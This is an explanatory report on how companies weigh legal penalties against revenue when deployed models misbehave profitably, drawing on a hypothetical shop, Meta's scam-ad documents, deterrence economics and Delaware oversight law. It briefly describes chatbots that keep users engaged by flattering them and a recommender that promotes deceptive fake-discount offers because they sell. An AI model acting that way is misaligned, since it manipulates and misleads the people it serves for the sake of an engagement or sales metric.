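# How companies weigh legal risk against revenue when a deployed model's misbehavior is profitable

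## The conflict and the people who decide it

Companies use machine-learning models to choose which ads people see, who gets a loan, what a shop recommends and what a chatbot replies. Profitable misbehavior occurs when a deployed model breaks the law, harms people or violates the company's own rules, and in doing so raises revenue, engagement (how much people use the product) or another figure by which the company measures the model. For example, an ad system may sell space to fraudsters, a lending model may reject more Black applicants than necessary, or a chatbot may keep people coming back by flattering them. According to the Reuters articles in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, Meta's staff projected in late 2024 that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about a tenth of that year's revenue, an estimate Meta has since called too inclusive.

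When an ordinary model error lowers sales, such as a shop's recommendation model showing snow boots in July, someone with a revenue target notices the drop and fixes the model within days, without any legal pressure. When a model earns money by misleading customers, sales rise, so the people best placed to fix it have a reason to leave it alone and often no reason to look for a problem.

A company's decision depends on whether the misbehavior looks profitable to the staff who decide. They go by this quarter's figures, so a loss that arrives years later has little influence on them. Over ten years, harm may well reduce profits. The executive responsible for Instagram's algorithm told a jury in Tennessee's case against Meta that protecting children also protects the bottom line, as Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits* reported.

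### A shop with misleading offers

A hypothetical online shop has $1 billion in yearly sales. Its engineers train a new recommendation model on past purchases to predict sales. The model ranks offers with fake discounts near the top, such as "was $120, now $50" for a lamp that nobody ever sold at $120. No one asked for this, but the model ranks such offers highly because they sell.

To find out whether the new model is better, the product team runs an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares the results. After two weeks, the team knows that visitors with the new model buy 2% more. Over a year, that comes to $20 million in extra sales and, at a margin of 25%, $5 million in gross profit.

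The harm takes longer to find. The extra sales consist of 400,000 orders of $50. Suppose each buyer pays $15 more than an honest seller would have charged. Together they lose $6 million, more than the shop gains. But $15 is not much to any one buyer, and only one in twenty complains. Those 20,000 complaints are easy to miss among the 2 million that customer service handles in a year. After some months, an analyst on the safety team notices a pattern, pulls a sample of offers and traces the problem to the model. She cannot change the ranking herself, so she writes to the product manager, who has already reported the $20 million as the team's achievement. Finance has put the $5 million into next year's forecast, so repairing the model now looks like a loss.

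She could ask for something short of switching the model off. The shop can run a second model that estimates the probability that each offer is misleading, and block any offer whose estimate is above a set level, called the enforcement threshold. Say 10,000 offers are misleading. With the threshold at 95%, the shop blocks 2,000 of them, plus 50 honest ones by mistake. At 60%, it blocks 7,000, plus 1,500 honest ones. A lower threshold protects more buyers but loses the shop some honest sales, and the merchants behind those sales will complain with good reason. In practice, Meta banned advertisers only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, according to the articles that the Pulitzer Prizes honored.

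### What the law can take

The shop's legal exposure consists of the fines, damages, court orders and legal costs it might face over these offers. A fine, or civil penalty, goes to the state as punishment. Damages compensate the people harmed for their losses. A court order requires the company to do something or to stop doing something. If the revenue is large enough, a company can pay fines and damages out of it and carry on, but a court order can end the revenue.

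New Mexico's case against Meta over harm to children shows the contrast between ordering a company to pay and ordering it to change its product. A jury ordered $375 million in civil penalties in March 2026, and a judge added $567 million in August. The judge also told Meta to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, restrict its AI chatbots and show warnings, according to Huamani and Schuettler's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). Meta says it will appeal. The Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) put Meta's 2025 profit at about $60 billion. The two sums total $942 million, less than six days' profit, and investors seemed unconcerned. The cap on hours covers only New Mexico and has no deadline, but if other states copied it, it would directly reduce the user time that Meta sells to advertisers.

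Courts can also restrict what a model outputs. Glyn Moody, on Techdirt's *algorithm* page, described a temporary injunction from a Munich court that bars Google from spreading false claims about two publishers through the AI summaries above its search results. Google cannot comply by paying money, so its engineers have to stop the summaries from making those claims.

Some harm, such as disparate impact, is hard to see in any single decision. Disparate impact is disproportionate harm to a legally protected group from a rule or model that does not use group membership. A lending model that never receives an applicant's race can still reject Black applicants more often, for example because it uses the school they attended. If the school also helps to predict repayment, dropping it costs the lender money. The lender then has the shop's problem and must also decide how much accuracy it ought to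 give up.

### Who sees the gain and who can act

People within a company disagree about how to weigh legal risk against revenue. *Internal Fractures* (2024), a study of Meta's public materials, found three competing standards behind the platform's decisions: engagement, public debate and wellbeing. In the invented shop, particular people hold the competing interests.

| Who | What they answer for | What reaches them | What they can do |
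|---|---|---|---|
| Product and growth teams | Sales, engagement, launches | The 2% gain, within two weeks | Build, launch and change the model |
| Safety or integrity team | Violations found and removed | Complaints and samples, months later | Measure, advise, block offers within set limits |
| General counsel, the company's chief lawyer | Advising and defending the company | Whatever somebody brings | Advise; delay a launch by calling it unlawful |
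| Chief compliance officer | Preventing and detecting breaches of law and company rules | The offers, if anyone reports them as a breach | Investigate and report upward; block only if the company grants that power |
| Finance | Forecasts and budgets | $5 million in next year's forecast | Set targets; object to lost revenue |
| Chief executive | Profit, growth, share price | A summary, if the dispute climbs that far | Overrule everyone below |
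| Board of directors | The company's value and its legal duties | What executives put on the agenda | Demand reports; replace the chief executive |

According to accounts from inside technology companies, the decision to stop a model is made outside the legal and compliance offices, although the titles of general counsel and compliance officer suggest otherwise. In *Written Testimony of Alex Roetter*, Roetter (2022) told a Senate committee that when he ran engineering at Twitter, executives met about once a week to review the running experiments and stop, widen or launch each one. Product and engineering ran the meeting. Lawyers, finance and safety staff had a minor say and often did not attend. Engineers won promotion fastest by showing that their work had raised growth or revenue.

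That is one man's account of one company, but staff elsewhere describe something similar. In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who work on AI ethics at technology companies. These workers could usually measure a problem without much resistance, but getting it fixed meant bargaining with a product team that made the final decision. One recalled that three months before a major launch, the message was "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

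Product managers do not feel that powerful. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 of them and surveyed 303 people in product roles. The interviewees mostly saw themselves as upholding standards that leaders had set, and some assumed that another team had already checked the product. One complained that promotion depends on shipping, so anyone who holds up a release hurts their own chances. In the survey, commitment from leadership was associated with roughly two to four times the odds of each safety practice, although the same respondents reported both. Ethics staff in the other study say product decides, while these product managers look to leadership or to some other team. Seniority does not always help. McQue (2026), in *TikTok staff raised child safety alarms*, quoted a TikTok executive who had fought for months for a fix against "people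 who didn't think the harms are severe enough".

Pay also gives executives and directors a reason to favor revenue. At listed American companies, the top executives, usually including the finance chief and the general counsel, receive much of their pay in shares, and directors normally receive some as well. A company can tie bonuses to safety, but it then needs a way to measure safety, whereas sales figures are available every day. When Facebook added progress on social issues to its bonus formula, its technology chief, Mike Schroepfer, told Fortune (2019) that there was no easy formula for measuring that progress.

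### Four ways to settle it

The shop could simply compare the expected legal cost with the gain. Suppose its lawyers put the chance of a case at 10% a year and the bill at $20 million. The expected cost is 0.10 × $20 million, or $2 million. That is less than the $5 million gain, so the shop keeps the model. The buyers' $6 million counts only to the extent that a court might make the shop repay it.

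The company could instead forbid fake discounts, whatever they earn, so that revenue is no longer a consideration. The oversight duty in Delaware company law supports this approach. It obliges directors and officers to set up reporting on legal risks and act on warnings. But someone still has to find the breaches, and people then tend to argue about what counts as one, such as whether "was $120" is false if a merchant listed a lamp at that price for a single day.

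Or the shop could give someone a veto. Lawyers already come closest to having one. An interviewee told Ahlawat and colleagues that a single lawyer who calls a change a legal requirement "will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". Another said that a fairness fix has virtually no chance if it seriously harms the product and addresses no legal risk in the near or medium term. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how the general counsel words her advice. If she writes that the discounts are unlawful, the shop will end them, but if she writes that they carry some risk, the shop will go back to comparing costs. Legal review also doesn't guarantee a good decision. Reuters reported, in a series reprinted by the Pulitzer Prizes, that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff approved chatbot rules that permitted romantic conversations with children. Meta removed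 those passages after the reporter asked about them, and called them erroneous.

The remaining way is to let the safety team lose a set amount of money. In *Why Facebook's Responsible A.I. Team Needs to Be Able to Lose Money*, Walk (2021) feared that such teams would study a company's products but never get permission for changes that hurt business metrics. With a budget of 0.1% of sales, or $1 million a year, the shop's analyst could block the worst offers the same afternoon without asking anyone, but she would have to leave at least $19 million of the $20 million alone. When a company treats the same number as a ceiling, it is a revenue guardrail, an internal limit on how much revenue a safety or enforcement measure may cost.

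### How outsiders learn of these decisions

Companies rarely publish decisions like these, so most of the detail comes from leaks and lawsuits. Leaked documents contain dated figures that staff wrote for one another, which makes them good evidence of what somebody in the company knew and when. They are weaker evidence of what the company decided, since a memo may record a proposal that was never adopted. Meta's spokesman said the Reuters documents gave "a selective view". TikTok's spokesman, in OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024), accused NPR of cherry-picking quotes and taking outdated documents out of context. These complaints are fair in principle, but the companies hold the rest of the documents, and Meta declined to give Reuters a corrected estimate of its scam revenue after calling its own estimate too high.

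A leak may also fail to reveal who made the decision. Stanciuc (2026), in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows*, reported that TikTok had kept a safety change from 10% of its American users to measure engagement. Two senators then demanded the name of every employee who knew of the experiment and the date executives learned of it, according to Fortune (2026).

Lawsuits reveal more, because in discovery a court forces a party to hand over internal records. An advocate told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) that suits against social media companies were "how we finally started to get the truth". But the plaintiffs' lawyers choose what to quote. The television station KOAA cited one such brief, which quoted Brian Boland, a former Meta vice president, on user safety: "I really think they don't care." Boland resigned in 2020, and the lawyers had no reason to quote colleagues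 who disagreed with him. A finding by a judge or jury deserves more weight because they have heard both sides.

Leaks and lawsuits also mostly expose the misbehaving models that companies left running, however many others they repaired. If the shop's analyst wins her argument and the engineers retrain the model, no customer sues and no employee has a grievance to take to a reporter.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who do responsible AI work. More than 120 mentioned that companies often give this work low priority, and many described leaders pushing back when it costs money or delays a launch. But 106 of the studies relied on interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews can show how the conflict feels to the people in it, but not how often companies give way to commercial pressure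 or whether a stronger compliance officer would have changed the result.

Monitors are outside parties who test a company's conduct under an agreement or court order and report on it. They can use the company's own data and follow what happens after a problem comes to light, but the agreement or order limits what they may examine, and the companies involved have usually faced an accusation first. Statistical studies can include companies that never had a scandal, which makes them the best check on this selection bias. They provide less detail, because a researcher can count compliance officers and fines across a thousand firms but seldom learns what any of those officers advised about a particular model.

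## Comparing the expected penalty with the revenue

The shop's lawyers multiplied a 10% chance of a case by a $20 million bill and compared the result with the gain. The economist Gary Becker worked out the theory behind that comparison in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats an offender as someone who breaks a rule when the gain is worth the risk. For a company that cares only about its average result, breaking a rule pays when

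g > p × F

where g is the gain, p is the probability of punishment and F is the penalty. With the shop's gain of $5 million a year and a 10% chance of punishment, the penalty would have to exceed $50 million before the fake discounts stopped paying. If the penalty stayed at $20 million, the chance would have to exceed 25%.

Under this formula, a rare large fine deters as well as a frequent small one with the same expected value. This helps governments because raising fines costs less than hiring inspectors. Rare large fines work less well on managers who look only at this quarter's figures.

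Delay reduces the expected penalty in today's money, even for a company that plans far ahead. If the shop pays four years after the sales and can earn 10% a year on its money until then, the expected penalty shrinks from $2 million to about $1.4 million. With a delay of t years and a yearly return of r, the condition becomes g > pF / (1 + r)^t.

The gain should also be measured as profit rather than revenue, so the shop would count the $5 million, not the $20 million of extra sales.

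Many laws cap the fine, whatever the company earned. If the shop grew tenfold, its gain would rise to $50 million a year, but a $20 million fine would stay the same. A court can instead order a company to hand over what it gained, but the company still keeps the money whenever it isn't caught. With a 10% chance of punishment, a court would therefore have to take ten times the gain to leave the shop no better off on average.

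### How often companies get caught

The value of p is hard to estimate because undetected offenses aren't recorded. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates it using the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, after the scandal at its client Enron. Andersen's other clients had to hire new auditors, who examined their books with unusual suspicion. If these companies were no more dishonest than others, any extra fraud that came to light among them was fraud that normally stays hidden.

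The three economists estimated from that difference that only about a third of frauds at large listed American companies come to light in normal times. They also estimated that about one such company in ten is committing securities fraud in any given year. The true detection rate may be lower, since the new auditors presumably missed some frauds too. If p is one third, a penalty has to be more than three times the gain to deter, even if everyone who is caught pays.

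These figures cover companies that deceived investors, and no one has a comparable estimate for misbehaving models. A model's misbehavior could be easier to detect, because the model's decisions leave records that a court can demand, but it could also be harder to detect if most victims, like the shop's buyers, lose too little to complain.

### What Meta's staff expected to pay

Meta staff regarded regulatory fines over scam ads as certain and estimated how large they would be, according to the Reuters articles reprinted by the Pulitzer Prizes. One way to reduce the ads was universal verification, an identity check that every advertiser must pass before its ads can run. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, disputed several of the figures and what the staff concluded from them.

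| What staff estimated | Amount | Meta's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from all ads for scams and banned goods, 2024 | About $16 billion, or 10.1% of the total | "Rough and overly-inclusive"; it counted many legitimate ads |
| Revenue from "higher risk" scam ads, which show clear signs of fraud | About $7 billion a year | The documents give a selective view; user reports of scam ads fell 58% in 18 months |
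| Revenue from scam ads with higher legal risk, such as those impersonating a brand or public figure | $3.5 billion per half-year | Acting only when forced is not company policy |
| Penalties for scam ads | Up to $1 billion | No specific reply |
| Universal advertiser verification | About $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue | "Not a silver bullet"; verified advertisers already bring in 70% of revenue |

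The $7 billion a year and the $3.5 billion per half-year probably describe much the same ads, so adding them would be a mistake. In November 2024 a staff document compared the half-year figure with the fines and concluded that the revenue almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads." According to the same document, the company's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was the policy.

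The document compared a fine with revenue, which overstates the gain. Meta's profit in 2025 was about 30% of its revenue. At that rate, six months of these ads, with $3.5 billion in sales, would yield roughly $1 billion in profit, about as much as the largest penalty the staff expected. However, Meta might pay the fine only once, while the revenue recurs.

The margin on one more ad is probably well above 30%, because Meta pays for its servers and apps whether or not it sells that ad. But advertisers bid for each slot in an auction, so when Meta blocks a scam ad, another bidder can take the slot and Meta loses only the difference between the two prices. Outsiders cannot work out the net effect. Under the staff's own assumptions, the scam ads probably earned Meta more than the expected penalty, but by much less than the seven-to-one ratio of $7 billion to $1 billion.

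Verification looked far more expensive than paying fines. Meta's revenue in 2024 was $164.5 billion, so a 4.8% loss would have been $7.9 billion. With the $2 billion for the checks, verification could have cost $9.9 billion in the first year, ten times the largest expected penalty. Some of the lost revenue would have come from honest advertisers who never completed the check.

Only one threat in the documents was close to that size. Staff calculated that possible rules in Europe and Britain requiring Meta to cover its users' scam losses could cost the company up to $9.3 billion. Because this liability would grow with the losses, it would have brought the expected penalty close to the revenue.

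Even so, in October 2024 executives presented chief executive Mark Zuckerberg with what they called a moderate approach to reducing the ads, which concentrated on countries where regulators seemed about to act. They then settled on cutting the share of revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and to 5.8% in 2027. On 2024 revenue, the first cut comes to $4.6 billion a year. A company that weighed only a $1 billion fine against its revenue would not plan to give up that much unless it expected legitimate ads to replace most of it. Meta did limit the pace of the cuts through its 95% threshold for bans and a revenue guardrail that Stone says was only a projection.

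A company can also spend money to lower p. In 2024 Meta feared that Japan would make verification compulsory. Its staff noticed that Japanese regulators were judging the company by searching its public ad library, so they repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scams they found. Japan did not impose the rule, and Meta added the method to a playbook for other countries. Stone said this was not misleading because an ad deleted from the library is also gone from the platform. That is true of each deleted ad, but the staff chose their searches to match the regulators', so the regulators saw a cleaner platform than users did.

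### A fine that was large enough

Taiwan raised the penalty that Meta could expect for running scam ads. In 2023, after a sharp rise in ads for investment scams, it ordered platforms to verify anyone advertising financial products. Meta got the extra time it asked for but did not satisfy the regulators. In 2024 they demanded verification of all advertisers and told Meta it would face a $180,000 penalty for each unverified scam ad, according to the Meta staff documents reprinted by the Pulitzer Prizes.

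About 18% of Meta's advertising in Taiwan, worth some $342 million a year, broke the company's own rules on false advertising or banned products. At $180,000 per ad, fines on 1,900 ads would have canceled out a year of that revenue. An ad that earned Meta $1,000 was worth running only if the chance of a fine was below 1 in 180. Staff concluded that the fines would exceed all of Meta's profit in Taiwan and that leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying.

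Meta complied, rushing to verify advertisers before the deadline. Taiwan's digital ministry says that investment scam ads then fell by 96% and scam ads impersonating people by 94%. Meta's own tests found a smaller immediate drop, of up to 29%, in the markets that required verification. The ministry also scans ads with its own AI system and runs a website where people can report them, so the drop can't all be attributed to the fine. During 2025 Taiwan fined Meta about $590,000 for four violations, less than 0.2% of the $342 million. This small total is not a sign of weak enforcement, because a penalty that deters violations collects very little money.

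But the threat covered only ads shown in Taiwan. Scammers usually choose several countries for the same ad, and when Meta's system could not show an ad in Taiwan, it showed it more often in the others. "Revenue was redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries," staff wrote in March 2025, adding that the harm moved too. Compliance was cheaper because Meta kept much of the money it would otherwise have lost, so the $180,000 fine did not have to outweigh the full $342 million. If every large market had made the same demand at once, Meta would have had nowhere to send the ads and much more reason to resist.

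In late 2024, staff discussed a goal of verifying all advertisers worldwide before regulators required it, and the policy team planned to announce the goal in the first half of 2025. Meta postponed the announcement and then canceled it. The documents do not record why.

### The lawsuits over scam ads

Company law forbids directors from deliberately breaking the law for profit, even if the expected revenue exceeds the expected penalty. But it is not settled whether a platform breaks the law by running a fraudster's ad, and courts in several places now have to decide.

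The US Virgin Islands sued first, in December 2025, citing the Reuters reporting. The territory wants civil penalties, a court order and disgorgement, which means giving up the profits of illegal conduct. *Meta Seeks to Halt USVI Discovery Even After $18B Settlement* (Simon, 2026) reported on September 1 that Meta was seeking to have the case dismissed and that the judge had not yet decided whether discovery should continue in the meantime.

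In April 2026, the nonprofit Consumer Federation of America sued Meta in Washington, D.C., seeking damages, illegal profits and a court order on behalf of Facebook users there (*Class Action Complaint and Jury Trial Demand*, 2026). Santa Clara County, California, sued in May, seeking a court order, penalties and repayment of victims' losses, Fortune (2026) reported. The case page of the county's outside law firm, BLB&G's *People of the State of California v. Meta*, lists no ruling.

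Rhode Island sued Meta on October 22, becoming the first state to sue over scam ads. It wants a penalty for each violation, repayment to consumers, disgorgement and a court order (Horwitz and Paul, 2026, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*). Meta called the suit "unfounded" and said it had removed more than 159 million scam ads in the past year. None of the four plaintiffs has won a judgment yet.

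Meta's main defense is that it is not liable for other people's ads. *Defendant's Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), Meta's request to dismiss the Washington case, relies on Section 230, a 1996 American law that stops courts from treating an internet service as the publisher of what others post. Meta argues that fraudsters wrote the ads and that deciding which ads to take down is a publisher's job. It also argues that Facebook users agreed to bring disputes only in California, so no group can sue for them in Washington. In July, MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) reported the Federation's reply that Section 230 does not give Meta such sweeping immunity.

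Section 230 does not protect a company for content that it helps to create, so the newer suits focus on Meta's own software. Rhode Island's attorney general alleges in *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements* that Meta helped design the ads and used its data to aim them at people likely to respond. Some independent evidence supports the design claim. Horwitz placed test ads on Facebook and Instagram that promised a 10% return every week. By his account, reprinted by the Pulitzer Prizes, Meta's software offered ten AI-generated variants, one of which began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" If judges accept that the model wrote part of the pitch, Section 230 will be a much weaker defense.

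Private plaintiffs have struggled to hold Meta liable for scam ads. A federal judge threw out a case over fraudulent Facebook ads in June 2026, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026). Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* reported that two proposed class actions over investment scams that had cost people nearly $30 million were dismissed because federal securities law barred the claims. Another group of users is still in court, and MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) reported in September that Meta had asked a federal appeals court to end that case.

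Poland's digital minister asked the European Commission in August 2026 to fine Meta €250 million over scam ads, according to MLex's *Poland seeks €250m fine against Meta over online scams* (2026). That is well within what Meta's staff expected, but the legal maximum is higher than they expected. The EU's Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide yearly revenue, which is more than $12 billion for Meta.

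The staff's estimate has held up so far, mostly because the cases are young. The state and county suits could still prove it wrong, since their penalties apply to each violation. California allows up to $2,500 per violation of the laws that Santa Clara County cites, and 2.8 million violations at that rate would come to $7 billion. How a judge counts violations therefore matters far more than the amount set for each one. Delay also helps Meta. If one of these courts imposes a $1 billion penalty in 2028, the company will have collected four years of revenue since its staff wrote the November 2024 document.

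### Much larger bills for other conduct

Meta has received legal bills far above $1 billion for conduct unrelated to scam ads. Those bills don't show whether the forecast for scam ads was right.

In August 2026 Meta settled claims by nearly all the states that it had designed Instagram and Facebook to be addictive to children and had misled families about the harm. It will pay between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026). The higher figure applies if other platforms, including TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, accept similar terms. Meta denied wrongdoing, and a federal judge approved the agreement the same day, as Simon reported.

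Spreading the payments over ten years reduces their cost. If Meta paid $17.1 billion in ten equal yearly installments and could earn 8% on its money, the installments would be worth about $11.5 billion today.

New Mexico stayed out of the settlement. Its child-safety case had already produced the $942 million in penalties and other payments. In a separate case, which began after the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica obtained data from millions of profiles, a jury found in September that Facebook had misled people about how it handled their data. The jury counted 43.9 million violations, each carrying a penalty of up to $5,000 (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*), for a maximum of $219.5 billion. On October 21 a judge reduced the penalty to about $570 per violation and ordered Meta to pay $25 billion.

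Meta had asked for a limit of $3.45 billion and says it will win on appeal. Delay does not help Meta here as it usually does, because the debt grows by 15% a year, or about $10.3 million a day. A failed three-year appeal would add about $11 billion.

Meta's lawyers could hardly have predicted this figure from the company's other cases. Over the summer, 46 states and two territories had settled their own privacy claims against Meta for $459 million, less than $10 million each on average. When outcomes vary this much, the expected penalty depends mostly on rare and extreme results, which an estimate of F based on typical settlements leaves out. Even a 2% chance of a $25 billion award adds $500 million to the expected cost, half the highest total that Meta's staff foresaw for scam ads.

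New Mexico had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, arguing that Meta would change only if its share price suffered. The shares instead traded 2% higher after the ruling, according to *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026). That one-day movement is poor evidence of whether a penalty deters, because investors knew that the state had asked for more and that an appeal could shrink the award, and Meta was about to report its earnings the same day. The award was also less than 1.5% of Meta's $1.8 trillion market value.

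### Orders that prescribe behavior

A company can pay these sums and carry on, but a court order does not, in principle, give it that option. In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter defined a price as payment for doing something permitted and a sanction as punishment for doing something forbidden. He argued that lawmakers should set a price when they can measure the harm but do not know how much of the activity is best. They should use a sanction when they know what behavior they want but cannot measure the harm of departing from it.

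The youth settlement requires Meta to change its products as well as make payments. Meta must by default limit users under 18 to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and block their access between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta must also hide like counts from these users, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and offer a feed that isn't personalized by an algorithm. It must respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.

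With rules like these, states don't have to put a dollar value on each extra hour a teenager spends on Instagram. If an engineer finds that a new ranking model would keep 15-year-olds scrolling until 2 a.m., the extra revenue is irrelevant because the app is supposed to be closed to them.

A teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok, so the settlement tightens the limits if Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube accept comparable terms. According to the Minnesota Attorney General, the daily limit would then fall to one hour on each platform and the night block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., both for ten years. Meta would then pay more but lose fewer users to competitors.

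Enforcing an order still depends on somebody noticing a breach. The settlement appoints an independent auditor as monitor, who will have broad access to Meta's information, will report regularly and may take concerns directly to the attorneys general. This raises p for everything the order covers. If Meta breaks the order, the states can go back to the judge who approved it without having to prove the original case again. Judges can also fine a company for each day it disobeys, so the penalty grows until the conduct stops.

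An order's weakness is that it covers only what its drafters thought of. The two-hour limit expires after five years unless the rivals sign up, and a company barred from using like counts to keep teenagers interested can test other features the order doesn't mention. A payment tied to total harm would cover those features too, if anyone could measure the harm. The plaintiffs in the scam-ad cases are asking for both money and orders, and an order to verify every advertiser would probably cost Meta more than the fines its staff expected.

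### When the company cannot pay

Meta can pay any of these amounts, but a smaller company might not be able to. A company with $30 million in assets loses the same $30 million whether a court orders it to pay that amount or a hundred times as much, so raising the penalty above its assets adds no deterrence. If A is the company's assets, breaking the rule is profitable when g is greater than p multiplied by the smaller of F and A. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that companies unable to pay in full take too little care, because they won't have to pay for all the harm they risk.

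Character.AI, which ran chatbots that play fictional characters and companions, shows how small A can become. Investors once valued it at more than $1 billion. It announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December, the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

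Families had sued Character.AI over the deaths of children who used it. In one case, a Florida mother alleged that a chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character had caused her 14-year-old son's suicide. The order of events does not prove that the lawsuits ruined the company. Character.AI had agreed to settle with several families in January 2026, on undisclosed terms. It had also stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots in late 2025, which drove users away, and it paid to run large models for people who mostly chatted for free. Any of these, as well as the legal fees, could have contributed to the company's ruin.

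Deterrence depends less on what caused the bankruptcy than on what the managers of such a company expect while they can still change the product. A startup's founders and investors keep the gain if it succeeds, but if it fails they lose only what they put in, and the people who were hurt bear any harm beyond that. Founders and investors may therefore think a chatbot that keeps users talking by flattering them is worth the risk, even when the expected damages, if paid in full, would be several times the expected profit.

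Bankruptcy law weakens fines further. When an American company goes into liquidation, penalties that do not compensate anyone for a loss are paid only after the claims of ordinary creditors. A buyer can usually take over the product without the company's debts. Character.AI says its service will keep running under the new owner.

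## What company law says about profitable lawbreaking

The shop's expected penalty was smaller than its gain from the fake discounts. If the shop is incorporated in Delaware, the law does not let its directors use that as a reason to continue discounts they know are illegal. Most of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware, and Delaware law governs their directors wherever the companies do business.

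Directors are otherwise free to take risks, including foolish ones. Under the business judgment rule, a judge does not second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, with reasonable information and no personal stake, even if it cost the company a fortune. The shop's board could invest $20 million in a lamp factory that fails, and the directors would not be liable for the loss.

Strine (2011), in *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation*, explained why this freedom does not extend to breaking the law. He was then a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, which decides company disputes. In April 2010 an explosion at a Massey coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Massey had already pleaded guilty in 2008 to willfully violating safety standards after a fire killed two miners, and it had paid $20 million to settle some 4,500 alleged violations of its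 water permits. Its chief executive, Don Blankenship, told mine superintendents in 2005 to ignore anyone who asked them to do anything except "run coal", though he wrote days later that he had not meant to put profit before safety. Shareholders sued the directors for letting him run the company that way.

Strine wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers," because it lets people form a company only for lawful business and lawful acts. A director who knowingly makes the company break the law for profit is therefore disloyal to it, even if the shareholders get richer. Directors who dislike a rule can lobby against it, but they must try in good faith to obey it in the meantime. Strine was deciding whether to block a merger, so he judged only that the claims would survive a request to dismiss them, not whether anyone at Massey was liable.

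### The duty to find out

The duty of oversight limits directors' ability to escape a rule about knowing violations by deliberately staying ignorant. It comes from a 1996 ruling about Caremark, a healthcare company that had pleaded guilty to fraud and paid about $250 million because of its payments to doctors who sent it patients. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement that cost the directors nothing, but he wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that legal problems are reported to them. He called a claim that they had failed to do so "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

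In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's duty and defined two ways to breach it. Directors can fail to set up any reporting system, or they can have one and consciously ignore its warnings, which judges call red flags. Either way, the plaintiff must prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Even gross carelessness is not enough. The shareholders in *Stone* lost because their bank had a reporting system, even though the bank had paid $50 million for failing to report suspicious transactions.

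The Supreme Court also classed a breach as disloyalty, which puts directors at greater risk because a Delaware company's charter can waive the company's damages claims against them for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

For years judges dismissed nearly all such claims. That began to change with *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), about the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose contaminated products had killed three people. Managers had received reports of bacteria in the plants, but the board had no food safety committee and did not regularly discuss the subject. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the suit to proceed because a board must try to oversee the risks most central to its business, and food safety is central for an ice cream maker.

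The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. The case settled for $237.5 million, paid to the company, and Boeing agreed to create a safety committee and keep at least three directors with relevant expertise (Zurn, 2026, *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*).

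In January 2023, in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the same court ruled that officers also owe the oversight duty, each within their own area. It later dismissed the whole suit because the directors had responded to the problem. The extension to officers matters for models because a finance chief or general counsel is much more likely than a director to see a calculation like the shop's. In 2026 the court let oversight claims over sexual misconduct proceed against both senior officers and directors of eXp World Holdings, according to Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026).

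### The argument for breaking some rules

The law professors Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel took the opposite view in *Antitrust Suits by Targets of Tender Offers* (1982). They argued that managers have no general duty to obey economic regulations and should break them when doing so is profitable, though they excluded violence and other acts that are wrong in themselves. They saw the penalty as the legislature's measure of how much it wants companies to spend on obeying. Suppose a delivery van blocking a street does $50 of harm and gets a $50 ticket. If parking legally would cost the company $80 in lost time, society is $30 better off when the van blocks the street.

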